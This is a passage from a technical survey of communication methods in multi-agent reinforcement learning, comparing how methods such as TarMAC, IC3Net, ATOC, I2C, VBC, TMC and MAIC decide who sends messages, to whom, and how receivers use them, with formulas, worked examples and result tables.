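Here d is the length of the signature. In most of the experiments the signature had 16 numbers and the value 32.

In one test, four agents searched a grid of coloured shapes, each for its own colour. When agent 2 passed a blue shape, agent 4, which was looking for blue, began to weight agent 2's messages heavily, and agent 4 later reached the shape. Das and colleagues think the signature in agent 2's messages encoded the colour and the value encoded the location.

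The sender and receiver therefore share control over the weight. A sender can shape its signature to suit, say, all cars travelling from west to east, but it cannot address car 2 by name. The receiver computes the final weight, which also depends on how well competing messages match its query. The whole calculation is differentiable, so training can adjust signatures, queries and values together without labels for which agents should talk to each other.

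TarMAC can also run several rounds of messages before the agents act. After the first round, each agent updates its memory hⱼ with what it has received:

h′ⱼ = tanh(W [cⱼ, hⱼ])

where W is a learned matrix and tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. The agent then computes a new signature, value and query from h′ⱼ, and the exchange repeats. In the second round, an agent can pass on something it has just heard or look for something different.

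The original experiments compared TarMAC with agents that sent nothing and with agents that averaged all messages equally. The table gives success rates over five runs:

| Task | No messages | Plain average | TarMAC, one round | TarMAC, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four agents seek the same colour on a 50 × 50 grid | 83.6% | 89.5% | 89.5% | – |
| Four agents seek different colours on the same grid | 69.1% | 82.4% | 85.8% | – |
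| Up to 20 cars cross four connected junctions | 74.1% | 78.9% | 84.6% | 97.1% |
| Four agents find a fireplace in a simulated house | 62.1% | 64.3% | 68.9% | – |

Attention made no difference when all agents wanted the same colour, since a message that helps one of them helps them all. When the colours differed, it added 3.4 percentage points, not much more than the uncertainty in the two figures. The second round of messages had the largest effect, adding 12.5 points at the junctions. Longer messages hardly helped there, and a message value of one number did almost as well as one of 64 numbers.

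### What soft attention leaves unsolved

TarMAC sends every message to every agent, although it is often described as targeted. The receiver can give a message a low weight only after it has arrived. With 20 cars, one round of communication takes 380 deliveries of 48 numbers each, and a second round doubles that. In *Learning Efficient Communication Protocols for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yu and Zhong (2025) tested five methods at a junction with five cars and found that a second round reduced success per message by 29% to 50%.

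Another problem is that the weights, as with entities, depend only on how the messages score relative to each other. If an agent receives three irrelevant messages that all score 0, each gets a weight of one third, and the weights are the same if all three score −2. The receiver's network could learn to ignore the combined input in such cases, but it no longer receives the messages separately.

The agent therefore needs a null option, a harmless message to put its weight on. Das and colleagues let each agent attend to its own message, which improved performance, especially for agents that had already reached their goal and only had to stay there. If the agent's own message has a score of 2 and the other three have scores of −2 each, its own message takes about 95% of the weight and the other three share the remaining 5%. The softmax function never gives a weight of exactly zero, so some irrelevant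 content still gets through. Das and colleagues call this leakage and consider it a serious flaw when agents compete, since an agent cannot keep its state private. They suggest having each agent first decide whether to send anything.

### IC3Net: a gate trained by reward

A gate determines whether an agent sends a message. Its output is either 0 or 1, so gradients cannot pass through it as they do through an attention weight, and it needs its own training signal.

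Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018), in *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, added a gate gₖ to CommNet's average. In their method, IC3Net, the receiver's input is

cⱼ = (1 / (J − 1)) · C · Σ gₖ hₖ, summed over all agents k other than j

where J is the number of agents, hₖ is the memory of agent k and C is a learned matrix. The sender sets its gate one step ahead, and the setting applies to all receivers. If every gate is closed, the input is zero, so IC3Net has a true null option.

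The gate learns through REINFORCE, a rule that makes a sampled choice more likely when a high reward follows it. Each agent learns from its own reward, which reflects its choices more closely than a team average does. This reward is still a noisy signal because it also depends on everything else that happened in the episode.

Singh and colleagues studied the gate in a game where predators with limited vision search a grid for a stationary prey. When the predators had to divide the reward, they rarely sent messages, and they stopped once they reached the prey. The prey, trained as an agent with its own reward, also learned to stay silent, since its messages would have led the predators to it. When each predator's reward rose with the number that reached the prey, the predators almost always sent messages.

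This last result fits Pynadath and Tambe's theorem that a team with free messages can do no better than share everything. Singh and colleagues suggest fixing the gate open in fully cooperative tasks, and they also fixed it open at the traffic junction. IC3Net's higher success rate on the medium junction (89.3%, compared with 54.3% for CommNet) therefore shows the benefit of individual rewards, not of the gate. A team with a single shared reward gains nothing by closing its gates unless messages lower that reward or confuse the receivers.

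A gate can also be combined with attention, so that the sender decides whether to send a message and attention sets how much weight the receiver gives it. Das and colleagues tested this with ten predators on a 20 × 20 grid. The search took an average of 52.4 steps with IC3Net alone, 41.7 with TarMAC's attention added, and 35.6 with a second round of communication.

### ATOC: a gate trained on estimated gains

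Jiang and Lu (2018), in *Learning Attentional Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation*, trained a gate on labelled examples instead. In their method, ATOC, each agent consults its gate every T steps (15 in the experiments). If the gate opens, the agent becomes an initiator and forms a group with at most m of the agents it can see. Members are picked by a fixed rule: agents without a group first, then members of other groups, then other initiators, with the nearest chosen first in each category. As Maisonhaute and colleagues point out, ATOC's agents choose when to communicate but not with whom.

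The group stays together until the next decision. A recurrent network combines the members' internal states and returns a result to each member. An agent in two groups takes part in each group's exchange in turn, so it can carry information between them.

To label a decision, the critic scores each member's action twice, once for the action aⱼ it chose with the group's messages and once for the action āⱼ it would have chosen alone. The average difference over the group G is

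ΔQ = (1 / |G|) · Σ [Q(oⱼ, aⱼ) − Q(oⱼ, āⱼ)]

At the end of an episode, the algorithm rescales these differences so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. For example, if they range from −0.5 to 1.5, a group with a difference of 0.5 gets a label of 0.5. The gate then learns to predict the label from the initiator's internal state.

This signal is more direct than REINFORCE's, but it is only as accurate as the critic's estimates. The rescaling also makes the labels relative, so the worst exchange in an episode gets 0 and the best gets 1, even if all of them helped or all of them did harm.

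Jiang and Lu tested ATOC with 50 agents that had to spread out over 50 landmarks. Each agent could see only its three nearest teammates. ATOC earned a higher average reward than both CommNet and the same agents without messages. However, its agents can contact only teammates they can see, whose views may largely overlap with their own. Information that only a distant agent has can reach them only through a chain of groups.

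### I2C: scoring each link

*Learning Individually Inferred Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2020) introduced I2C, which evaluates each possible partner separately. Under I2C, agent i should contact agent j if j's action affects what i should do.

During training, a central critic estimates the value of combinations of actions, and the algorithm turns these values into probabilities for agent i's actions. It does so once with j's action taken into account and once without it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the two sets of probabilities, P and Q, are apart:

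D(P ‖ Q) = Σₐ P(a) · log(P(a) / Q(a))

Suppose two cars approach the same junction, and each should go only if the other brakes. Without knowing what the other car will do, the first is equally likely to go or brake. If it knows the other will brake, it always goes. The divergence is 1 · log(1 / 0.5), or about 0.69. If the cars are on separate roads, the other car's action doesn't affect what the first car does, and the divergence is 0.

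The algorithm stores each score with agent i's observation and agent j's identity. A small network, called the prior network, learns to predict the score from these two inputs. After training, agent i, the receiver, can therefore decide whom to contact without the critic and before anyone sends a message. I2C can apply the same measure to messages that have arrived, to find out whether an existing link still affects the receiver's decision.

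The label depends on j's action, but a message usually conveys what j has seen. A lookout that never moves may have spotted an enemy, but I2C could still give the link a low score because the lookout's action has no effect on what its teammates should do. The score also measures how much a decision changes, whether or not the change improves it.

### SMS: the average contribution of a message

The Shapley Message Selector (SMS) measures improvement. It relies on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. *Shapley Machine* (2025) lists this use of the Shapley value, as a criterion for forming links between agents, alongside its more common use in dividing credit for a team's reward. The general formula, as set out in *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (2025), is

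Φᵢ = Σ_C [ |C|! · (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

In SMS, the players are the n teammates who could send a message to one receiver. C is any set of these teammates that leaves out i, and v(C) is how well the receiver can do with that set's messages. The second bracket is the improvement from adding i's message, and the first bracket averages this improvement over every order in which the messages could arrive. A message that never adds anything has a value of 0.

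In a version of the button game, two teammates see which button is correct and B sees nothing. B chooses correctly half the time without a message and every time with one or both. The message that arrives first therefore adds 0.5 to B's chance of being right, and the other adds nothing. Averaged over both orders of arrival, each message has a Shapley value of 0.25.

SMS computes such values during training and fits a network to predict them from the receiver's local information. The receiver then requests only the messages with a positive predicted value. This removes useless messages but may keep duplicates, as in the example, where both messages have a positive value and B needs only one.

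The labels also take a lot of computation. *Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that an exact calculation requires considering 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, which is 1,023 for ten teammates and more than a million for twenty. *Receiver-Specific Interventional Valuation of Semantic Atoms for Budget-Constrained Multi-Agent Communication* (2026) continues this line of work by valuing pieces of information separately for each receiver under a limited budget.

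### The value of a question

All of these methods assume that the agents train together. In ad hoc teamwork, an agent must cooperate with teammates it has never met, so neither side can learn the other's communication code. *Expected Value of Communication for Planning in Ad Hoc Teamworks* (Macke, Mirsky and Stone, 2021) considers an agent that can ask its teammate simple questions about the teammate's goal, such as whether it is heading for one of three workstations.

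The value of a question q is the expected saving from knowing the answer:

V(q) = E[cost] − Σ P(r) · E[cost | r], summed over the possible answers r

The agent asks only if V(q) is greater than the cost of asking. In the button game, with rewards in place of costs, B's expected reward rises from 0.5 to 1 if it can ask A which button is correct, so V(q) is 0.5. B therefore asks only if asking costs less than 0.5, the same threshold as for A's message in the first section.

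Asking a teammate about its goal is useful only while the teammate's actions haven't revealed the goal and the agent is at a point where different goals call for different actions. In an example by Macke and colleagues, a teammate's goal may stay ambiguous until its fifth step. If the agent can follow the same path for either goal until step 4, it can benefit from asking at step 4 or 5. If the paths don't separate until step 7, the agent should just watch, because it will know the goal before it has to choose.

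These limits describe the worst case, and the teammate will often reveal its goal sooner. Macke and colleagues therefore calculate the expected number of steps before the teammate does something that rules out one of the goals. They use this number to estimate V(q) and then search for the best question.

In tests of the method on a 20 × 20 grid with 50 workstations, one agent had to bring the right tool to a worker whose destination it did not know. When there was no penalty for adding workstations to a question, the method did about as well as simpler rules. As the penalty grew, it did much better than those rules, partly because it asked 23% fewer questions in total when the penalty per workstation was 0.5 than when it was 0.

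The method needs several hours of computation for each map before the task begins. It also assumes that the teammate plans optimally, pauses its own work to answer, and always tells the truth. The agent must know all the possible goals in advance.

### Gating by disagreement between beliefs

A recent proposal replaces the learned gate with a fixed test. Kaman (2026), in *When to Communicate*, argues that two agents have little to tell each other if they already believe the same things. Each agent's network produces a belief b, a list of eight probabilities computed from its memory. Agent i sends to agent j if

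D(bᵢ ‖ bⱼ) > ε

where D is the KL divergence, the beliefs come from the previous step, and ε is a threshold that the designer sets. The eight categories have no fixed meaning. Training shapes them through the same reward signal as the rest of the network, while the gate itself learns nothing.

Kaman compared this gate with IC3Net's in the predator game, with five runs per setting. On a 10 × 10 grid, IC3Net was slightly ahead at every threshold. On a 20 × 20 grid, Kaman reports the best of four thresholds, 0.5, which gave a success rate of 42%, compared with 31% for IC3Net, and shortened the search from 75.3 steps to 73.8. With thresholds of 0.1 and 1.0, the search took slightly longer than with IC3Net. Kaman's IC3Net needed about 75 steps, far more than the 52.4 that Singh and colleagues reported, so it may have been a weak baseline.

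The gate did not reduce messages either, as IC3Net had a lower communication rate throughout training. In another task, where three agents had to cover three landmarks, the belief gate never closed at any threshold from 0.5 to 10. The agents still earned higher rewards than IC3Net's at thresholds of 1 and above, which suggests that the improvement came from the extra belief layer rather than the gate.

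The rule has two further weaknesses. Agent i needs agent j's latest belief to decide whether to send anything, so the agents must already be sharing their beliefs, and this traffic reduces any saving in communication. The divergence also depends on direction. For example, with two categories, if agent i's belief is (0.9, 0.1) and agent j's is (0.5, 0.5), the divergence is 0.37 from i to j and 0.51 from j to i. At a threshold of 0.5, agent j, which is undecided, sends a message to agent i, while agent i, which is fairly sure, sends nothing.

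### K-step reachability: choosing partners by travel distance

For agents that move around, distance is an obvious guide to who should talk to whom, but two agents on either side of a long wall are close together and still cannot help each other. Cheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Interference-Aware K-Step Reachable Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, count the steps that one agent would need to reach the other. They also add a penalty for danger along the way. For a known path, the distance works out as

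d = Σ [1 + I(x)], summed over the positions x on the path

where I(x) is the interference at x, which is higher near strong enemies and in the direction they are likely to attack. Two agents may communicate if d is at most K. With K = 9, a safe path of eight steps qualifies. If four of those steps have an interference of 0.5 each, the distance rises to 10 and the link is not allowed.

The algorithm then forms groups by making the agents with the most teammates in reach leaders and assigning every other agent to the smallest group whose leader it can reach. Each group learns its joint value with QMIX. A shared map and the grouping rule determine the routing, so neither sender nor receiver chooses it. Ranking potential leaders also requires comparing agents across the whole team, so the agents need some common source of information.

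Cheng and colleagues tested the method in StarCraft battles on maps with many obstacles, where it won most of its battles against seven other methods. On one of these maps they varied the rule while keeping the opponent the same:

| Rule for choosing partners | Final win rate |
|---|---|
| K = 3 | 75.5% |
| K = 6 | 79.9% |
| K = 9 | 83.6% |
| K = 12 | 73.7% |
| K = 9, without interference | 74.7% |
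| Straight-line distance instead of steps | 65.5% |

A small K cuts agents off from useful teammates, while a large K includes links whose estimated distance is unreliable. In a maze with twelve agents per side, the method left agents without any link 0.6% of the time, compared with 18% for straight-line distance and 21% for line of sight. But the advantage depends on the setting. By the end of training, the method won only about 56% of three-against-three battles, because there were few ways to group the agents and both methods found similar ones.

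### Routing over a graph

Many current methods treat the team as a graph, with agents as nodes and possible messages as links. A graph neural network combines the messages that arrive at each node. After one round, an agent has information from its direct neighbours, and after two, from their neighbours as well, so information can travel farther than any one agent can transmit.

Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues divide these methods by whether they need a proxy, a central node that collects every agent's message, works out the graph and returns a result to each agent. GA-Comm, for example, first uses hard attention to remove some links completely and then soft attention to weight the rest:

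hᵢ = Σ W_hard(i, j) · W_soft(i, j) · hⱼ, summed over all agents j other than i

If every hard weight is 0, the agent receives nothing, which solves the null-option problem. MAGIC repeats the procedure and can choose a new set of links for each round. Every agent must still transmit, even if the proxy removes its links, because the proxy needs everyone's message before it can decide. With 20 agents, this takes 40 messages, 20 to the proxy and 20 back, instead of the 380 needed for every agent to message every other directly. But the team depends on one node and on a perfect connection to it.

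Distributed methods limit communication to nearby agents. In DGN, each agent exchanges messages with nearby agents, weights the messages it receives by attention, and sends its updated state in a second round. LSC adds a hierarchy in which ordinary agents send messages only to local leaders, and the leaders exchange summaries with each other. An agent becomes a leader if no leader is within range and its learned score is higher than its neighbours'. HetNet learns separate attention weights for messages between different types of agent.

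Few of these methods were tested under unreliable network conditions. Among those that Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues compared, only HetNet was tested with limited bandwidth and only MAGEC with lost messages. DGN and LSC were tested with the largest teams in that comparison, up to 60 agents.

The order in which agents send messages can matter as much as which agents are linked. In *Network Topology and Information Efficiency of Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) learned a graph without loops, so that some agents send their observations and intended actions first and others respond to them. Five identical predators finished in 16.3 steps with about 98 messages per episode, while with MAGIC they took 13.5 steps and 331 messages. When the agents had different roles, the ordered graph needed the fewest steps and messages, with 20.4 steps and 138 messages, compared with 25.9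 and 435 for HetNet. Shuffling the order made little difference to the identical agents but seriously harmed the performance of the specialised ones. Ordering the messages adds delay, since later agents have to wait for earlier ones.

### Choosing a method

For a small team with plenty of bandwidth, TarMAC's attention is a sensible starting point because it needs no extra labels. When bandwidth is limited, agents need a way to decide whether to send a message, and to whom, before they transmit. *T2MAC* (2024) also selects partners, but as part of a system for judging evidence (see "Deciding how far to trust a teammate's message"). The training difficulty in the table is a judgement based on the signals each method needs.

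| Method | Who decides | Bandwidth | Team size | Training difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TarMAC | Sender and receiver set the weight together | No saving | Tested with up to 20 agents; traffic grows with the square of the team | Low: gradients reach every part |
| IC3Net | Sender, for all receivers at once | Saves messages only if silence pays | Tested with up to 10 predators | High: noisy reward signal |
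| ATOC | Initiator decides when; a fixed rule picks partners | Limited by group size | Tested with 50 agents | Medium: needs an accurate critic |
| I2C | Receiver | Contacts only influential teammates | One prediction per possible partner | Medium: needs a central critic |
| SMS | Receiver | Drops useless messages but may keep duplicates | Exact labels take twice the work for each added teammate | High: labels are slow to compute |
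| Value of a question | Receiver | Asks only if the gain exceeds the cost | Tested with two agents | No joint training, but needs a model of the teammate |
| Belief divergence | Fixed threshold | Uncertain, since agents must share beliefs | Tested with up to 10 agents | Low for the gate, but each task needs its own threshold |
| K-step reachability | Shared map and grouping rule | Messages stay within groups | Tested with up to 18 agents per side | Medium: needs a map and a model of interference |
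| Graph with a proxy | Central node | Two messages per agent per step | Tested with up to 27 agents | Medium: must learn the links as well |
| Distributed graph | Range limits, leaders or learned weights | Local links, multiplied by the number of rounds | Tested with up to 60 agents | Medium: several rounds to train through |

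## Sending advice: messages that change a teammate's action values

Most of the methods described so far use informative messages, so the receiver's network has to learn what each message implies for its actions. With an incentive message, the sender works out how the receiver's action values should change and sends one number per action for the receiver to add to them.

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Agent Incentive Communication via Decentralized Teammate Modeling*, compare sending advice to the way people often give each other tailored suggestions instead of reciting what they know. Their method, MAIC, creates a separate message for each receiver, as NDQ did, and adds messages to action values, as VBC and TMC did.

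### One number per action

Suppose an agent can go left, go right or stay. Its own network prefers left, and two teammates each send it a message:

| | Left | Right | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own values | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Message from the first teammate | −0.18 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Message from the second teammate | 0.05 | −0.01 | 0 |
| Total | 0.87 | 1.15 | 0.5 |

The agent now goes right, but it can't infer the reason from the numbers, which could be the same whether the first teammate saw an enemy on the left or an ally in trouble on the right.

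Only the differences between the entries affect the choice, so adding the same amount to all three actions would not change it. The agent's own values are 0.2 higher for left than for right, but the two messages together add 0.48 more to right than to left, so the agent chooses right.

The receiver does not weight these messages, so it cannot halve a message or ignore one from an unreliable teammate. A message of (0, 10, 0) would make it move right unless its own values favoured another action by more than 10, so a large enough message can determine the action. In ADMAC, the receiver does weight messages (see "Deciding how far to trust a teammate's message").

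Yuan and colleagues argue for adding messages to the receiver's action values because informative messages give the receiver more situations to learn responses for. An agent with 100 possible histories that can receive 50 different messages faces up to 5,000 combinations. If it adds the messages to its action values instead, it has to learn its own values for only 100 histories, and the sender learns what to add. Neural networks don't learn each combination separately, so the saving is smaller than these numbers suggest, but the receiver still has less to learn.

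However, the sender's advice cannot depend on anything only the receiver knows. For example, in a variant of the button game, A sees one random bit and B sees another, and B should press left if the bits match and right if they differ. Without a message, B chooses correctly half the time. If A sends its bit as information, B can compare the two bits and always choose correctly.

Now suppose A sends numbers for B to add, without knowing B's bit. Let D₀ and D₁ be B's own preference for left over right when its bit is 0 or 1, and let d₀ and d₁ be the push towards left that A sends when A's bit is 0 or 1. To be right every time, B needs

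D₀ + d₀ > 0 and D₁ + d₁ > 0 (the bits match)

D₀ + d₁ < 0 and D₁ + d₀ < 0 (the bits differ)

Adding the inequalities in the first line gives D₀ + D₁ + d₀ + d₁ > 0, while adding those in the second gives the same sum < 0. These contradict each other, so B can be right in at most three of the four cases. In the original button game, B had no information of its own, and advice worked just as well as information. An incentive message therefore suits a sender that can tell what situation the receiver is in, which is why MAIC gives each agent a model of its teammates.

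### NDQ: a separate informative message for each receiver

*Learning Nearly Decomposable Value Functions Via Communication Minimization* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) proposed NDQ for teams whose members can usually act alone but occasionally need to hear from each other. Agent i's encoder takes i's history and the identity of receiver j, and outputs the centre of a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with a fixed spread. The message is a random draw from this distribution and enters j's network as extra input.

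Two additional training goals shape the messages. The first is to maximise the mutual information between the message and the receiver's action. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero if the two are unrelated and never negative. The second goal is to keep the entropy of the messages low, which in practice pulls their centres towards zero unless a different value is useful. For agent i the objective is

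J = Σⱼ [ I(Aⱼ ; Mᵢⱼ | Tⱼ, M₋ᵢⱼ) − β · H(Mᵢⱼ) ]

where Aⱼ is the receiver's action, Mᵢⱼ the message, Tⱼ the receiver's history, M₋ᵢⱼ the messages from everyone else, and β the importance of brevity. After training, the sender drops every part of a message whose centre lies close to zero.

In one test, three sensors stand in a row with one area between each neighbouring pair. Two sensors must scan the same area at once to locate a target there, and each scan reduces the reward by 5. A target worth 20 is always in the first area, and one worth 30 appears in the second area half the time. When the second target is present, sensors 2 and 3 should scan it and sensor 1 should switch off, for a net reward of 20. Otherwise sensors 1 and 2 should scan the first area, for a net reward of 10. The best possible average reward is therefore 15 per step.

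QMIX reached 12.5, the average the team gets if sensor 1, which cannot see the second area, scans at every step and wastes 5 half the time. With β at 0.001, NDQ fixed this with the minimum communication, a single bit about the second target from sensor 3 to sensor 1. With β at 1 the agents sent nothing, and with β at 0.00001 sensor 2 also sent sensor 1 the same information.

Wang and colleagues also ran NDQ on six StarCraft battles, with the units' sight range cut from 9 to 2 to make messages matter more. NDQ beat QMIX, both alone and combined with TarMAC, and removing 80% of NDQ's messages hardly changed its win rates. Removing all of them lowered the win rates sharply, so the remaining 20% contained information the agents needed.

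### VBC and TMC: adding the same message everywhere

In the same year, Zhang, Zhang and Lin (2019), in *Efficient Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Variance Based Control*, had the receiver add each message to its own action values instead of treating it as extra input. Each message is as long as the list of actions, so the two can be added directly. They chose addition to avoid extra parameters. At each step, an agent produces one message for all receivers.

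In VBC, the receiver first checks the gap between its two highest action values. It acts alone if the gap is large and asks its teammates for help if the gap is small. A teammate replies only if the entries of its message have high variance, since a message with equal entries could not change the receiver's choice.

The agent in the example above has a gap of 0.2, so with a threshold of 1 it would ask. The variance is about 0.05 for the first teammate's message and 0.0007 for the second's. If teammates reply only when the variance is above 0.01, the agent receives only the first message. Its totals become 0.82, 1.16 and 0.5, and it still goes right.

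VBC thus gives the receiver some control over whether it gets messages, but any message it receives is added in full to its action values. An agent that is confident but wrong may never ask for messages, for example when it is heading into an ambush that only a teammate has seen. Training reduces this danger by penalising the variance of messages, so that few of them would overturn a large gap in action values, but this also limits how strongly a teammate can warn. In StarCraft battles, VBC's win rates were 20% higher on average than those of the other methods tested, with between a half and a tenth of the communication.

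A later paper by the same three researchers, *Succinct and Robust Multi-Agent Communication With Temporal Message Control* (Zhang, Lin and Zhang, 2020), drops the request and lets the sender decide when to transmit. Its method, TMC, relies on an agent's messages changing little from one step to the next. The sender broadcasts a new message only if it differs enough from the last one sent or if a time limit has passed. Each receiver stores the last message from every teammate and keeps adding it to its own action values until the message expires.

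An old message can cause a wrong choice. In an example from the paper, an agent's own values are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, and its stored message from a teammate is (2.3, 2.8, 0.2), so the totals are 2.8, 2.9 and 0.3 and it takes the second action. The teammate's current message is (2.4, 2.7, 0.2), but the teammate doesn't send it because it is too similar to the stored one. With the current message, the totals would have been 2.9, 2.8 and 0.3, and the agent would have taken the first action. TMC therefore adds two terms to the training loss. One makes an agent's successive messages more alike, and the other widens the gap between the two highest totals so that small changes in a message rarely change which action the agent takes.

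In this example the message contributes far more to the totals than the receiver's own values do. Agents that depend this heavily on messages perform poorly when messages are lost. The TMC researchers recorded three loss patterns on a real wireless link and replayed them in StarCraft. Under the worst pattern, in which 15.6% of messages were lost on average, VBC's win rate fell to zero in every battle tested, as did that of SchedNet, an earlier method in which only some agents may transmit at each step. In both methods a lost message counted as zero, whereas TMC's receivers kept using the stored message, which was usually close to the missing one. TMC had the best overall results under all three patterns.

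Training with message loss helped only if the pattern of loss stayed the same. A version of the additive scheme without TMC's two extra terms, trained with light message loss, won 60% of battles between 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots when message loss was light and 2% when it was heavy.

### MAIC: separate advice for each teammate

MAIC keeps the addition but gives every receiver its own message. At each step, agent i does the following for each teammate j:

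1. An encoder takes agent i's history τᵢ and j's identity dⱼ, and outputs the mean μᵢⱼ and spread σᵢⱼ of a Gaussian distribution with several dimensions. A random draw from it, zᵢⱼ, is agent i's current model of teammate j.
2. A second network turns τᵢ and zᵢⱼ into the content vᵢⱼ, a vector with one number per action.
3. A query qᵢ, computed from τᵢ, and a key kᵢⱼ, computed from zᵢⱼ, set the weight αᵢⱼ that agent i gives to teammate j.
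4. Agent i sends the product, mᵢⱼ = αᵢⱼ vᵢⱼ.

The weight comes from a softmax over the recipients:

αᵢⱼ = exp(λ qᵢ · kᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(λ qᵢ · kᵢₘ), summed over all teammates m

where a larger λ concentrates the weight on fewer teammates. Each receiver j then adds what it gets to its local values:

Qⱼ(τⱼ, ·) = Qⱼˡᵒᶜ(τⱼ, ·) + Σᵢ mᵢⱼ, summed over all teammates i

The two messages in the first example could have arisen as 0.9 × (−0.2, 0.4, 0) and 0.1 × (0.5, −0.1, 0). The first teammate's content favours right over left by 0.6, and the second's favours left over right by 0.6. If the second teammate had also used a weight of 0.9, these preferences would have cancelled out, and the agent would have stayed with left, with totals of 1.27 for left and 1.07 for right. The agent's choice therefore depended on how much of their weight the two senders gave to that agent.

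TarMAC uses a softmax too, but there the weights of all messages arriving at one receiver add up to 1. In MAIC, the weights that one sender gives out add up to 1, so there is no such limit on what a receiver gets. Yuan and colleagues print the weights for one moment of a foraging game with four agents:

| Sender | To agent 1 | To agent 2 | To agent 3 | To agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | – | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
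| Agent 2 | 0.00 | – | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Agent 3 | 0.00 | 0.04 | – | 0.96 |
| Agent 4 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 0.20 | – |

Agent 4 receives a total weight of 2.02 and agent 1 only 0.11. Even a weight of 1 does not limit the size of a message, because the content vᵢⱼ can be as large as training makes it.

Like TarMAC's attention, a softmax over recipients also lacks a null option. A sender with nothing useful to contribute must still give out a total weight of 1, so it can avoid influencing its teammates only by making the content small. In the table, agent 1 gave 94% of its weight to agent 2 even though it was too far away to see the others well. Yuan and colleagues describe its weights as slightly arbitrary.

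One reason may be the entropy penalty, which rewards lopsided weights whether or not the sender has grounds for them:

L_c = −Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ log αᵢⱼ

An equal split between three teammates has an entropy of 1.10. Agent 4's weights have 0.82 and agent 1's have 0.23. The purpose of the penalty is to make weak links easy to find, so that the sender can drop every link with αᵢⱼ < δ/n, where n is the number of agents and δ is a threshold of at most 1. At δ = 1, eight of the twelve links in the table would go. (For a test of such pruning, see "Measuring whether communication improves coordination".)

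The full training loss has three parts:

L = L_TD + λ_m L_m + λ_c L_c

L_TD is the squared error of the team's joint value, L_m is a loss for the teammate models, and the two λ factors set the importance of the extra terms. The table compares MAIC with its forerunners:

| Method | How a message enters | Content | Who can keep a message out |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDQ | Extra input | Separate for each receiver | The sender drops parts near zero; the receiver's network can learn to discount the rest |
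| VBC | Added to action values | Same for all | The receiver asks only when unsure; the sender replies only if its message could matter |
| TMC | Added to action values | Same for all | The sender, when its message has hardly changed |
| MAIC | Added to action values | Separate for each receiver | The sender, through its weights |

### How the team's error trains the sender

No agent in MAIC receives a reward for giving good advice. The training signal is the usual squared gap between the joint value, which the mixing network now computes from the agents' totals, and its target y:

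L_TD = (y − Q(**τ**, **a**))²

Suppose the agent in the example went right, the estimate was 5 and the target is 6. The team did better than predicted, so the algorithm raises the agent's score for right. That score is the sum of the agent's own value and one entry from each message, so the correction reaches all of them. It also reaches the networks that produced the messages, where it adjusts the content and the weights. The entries for left and stay receive no direct correction at this step because the agent did not take those actions.

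DIAL trains senders in a similar way, but the training signal has to pass through the receiver's network. If that network has learned to ignore messages, the sender learns nothing. Adding messages directly to the receiver's action values avoids this problem because the receiver can't ignore them. Its teammates get a training signal as long as the receiver's action values affect the joint value.

However, the signal determines only the total. If the score for the action "right" should rise by 0.3, the receiver's own value or one of the messages could rise by 0.3, or all three could rise by 0.1. A message is therefore not an estimate of anything by itself, just as an individual score in VDN is not a forecast of the reward. For the same reason, the receiver's own values may not lead to good decisions when messages are missing.

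Each agent can still choose its action alone when it receives messages, which is the property that makes QMIX practical. MAIC's messages depend on the senders' histories and the random draws zᵢⱼ, not on the actions the senders are about to take, so they are fixed numbers once they arrive. An agent that switches to another action changes only its own total, so the argument from the first section still holds, with totals in place of the agents' own values.

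This would fail if a message depended on the sender's current action. A sender that switched actions would then also change its teammates' totals, so the action with its own highest total might not be the best for the team.

### What the teammate loss can guarantee

Yuan and colleagues intend the teammate loss L_m to make the model zᵢⱼ informative about what teammate j will do. They want to maximise the mutual information between zᵢⱼ and j's action aⱼ, which is hard to compute, and so they work with a lower bound:

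I(zᵢⱼ ; aⱼ | τᵢ, dⱼ) ≥ E[ −D( p(zᵢⱼ | τᵢ, dⱼ) ‖ q(zᵢⱼ | τᵢ, aⱼ, dⱼ) ) ]

Here p is the encoder's Gaussian, q is a second learned distribution that also takes the teammate's action as input, and D is the KL divergence between them. L_m is the sum of D over all pairs of agents.

A KL divergence is never negative, so the right side is at most 0, while mutual information is always at least 0. The inequality therefore holds for any teammate model, even one that produces pure noise. Raising the right side to its maximum of 0 guarantees only that mutual information is at least 0, which is already true.

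The loss has the same gap. The distribution q has all the inputs that p has, plus the action, so it can match p exactly by ignoring the action. L_m is then 0 whatever the encoder has learned.

NDQ's printed bound can't be positive either, because its derivation drops an entropy term, but its loss is still lower for more informative messages. NDQ trains a network to predict the receiver's action from the message and the receiver's history. In the button game, if A's message reveals the correct button, the prediction is always right and the bound is 0. If the message is noise, the prediction is right half the time and the bound is −0.69. Restoring the dropped term adds 0.69 to both, which gives the true mutual information, 0.69 and 0. MAIC's teammate loss, by contrast, can be 0 in both cases.

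A teammate model can also learn from prediction errors, as AIM's does. In *Dreaming Of Others* (2026), an agent likewise keeps a separate description of its teammate. A decoder turns this description into probabilities for the teammate's next action, so a description that contains nothing about the teammate would predict badly.

MAIC's teammate models may still be useful, because the team's error also trains them. Yuan and colleagues plotted the models from the foraging game and found that the senders' models of agent 1, which was often out of sight, differed much more from each other than their models of the other three agents did. This suggests that the models reflect what each sender can see, but the plot shows only one moment from one game. The ablations, in which the researchers removed parts of MAIC and retrained it, are better evidence.

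### Results on foraging, Hallway and StarCraft

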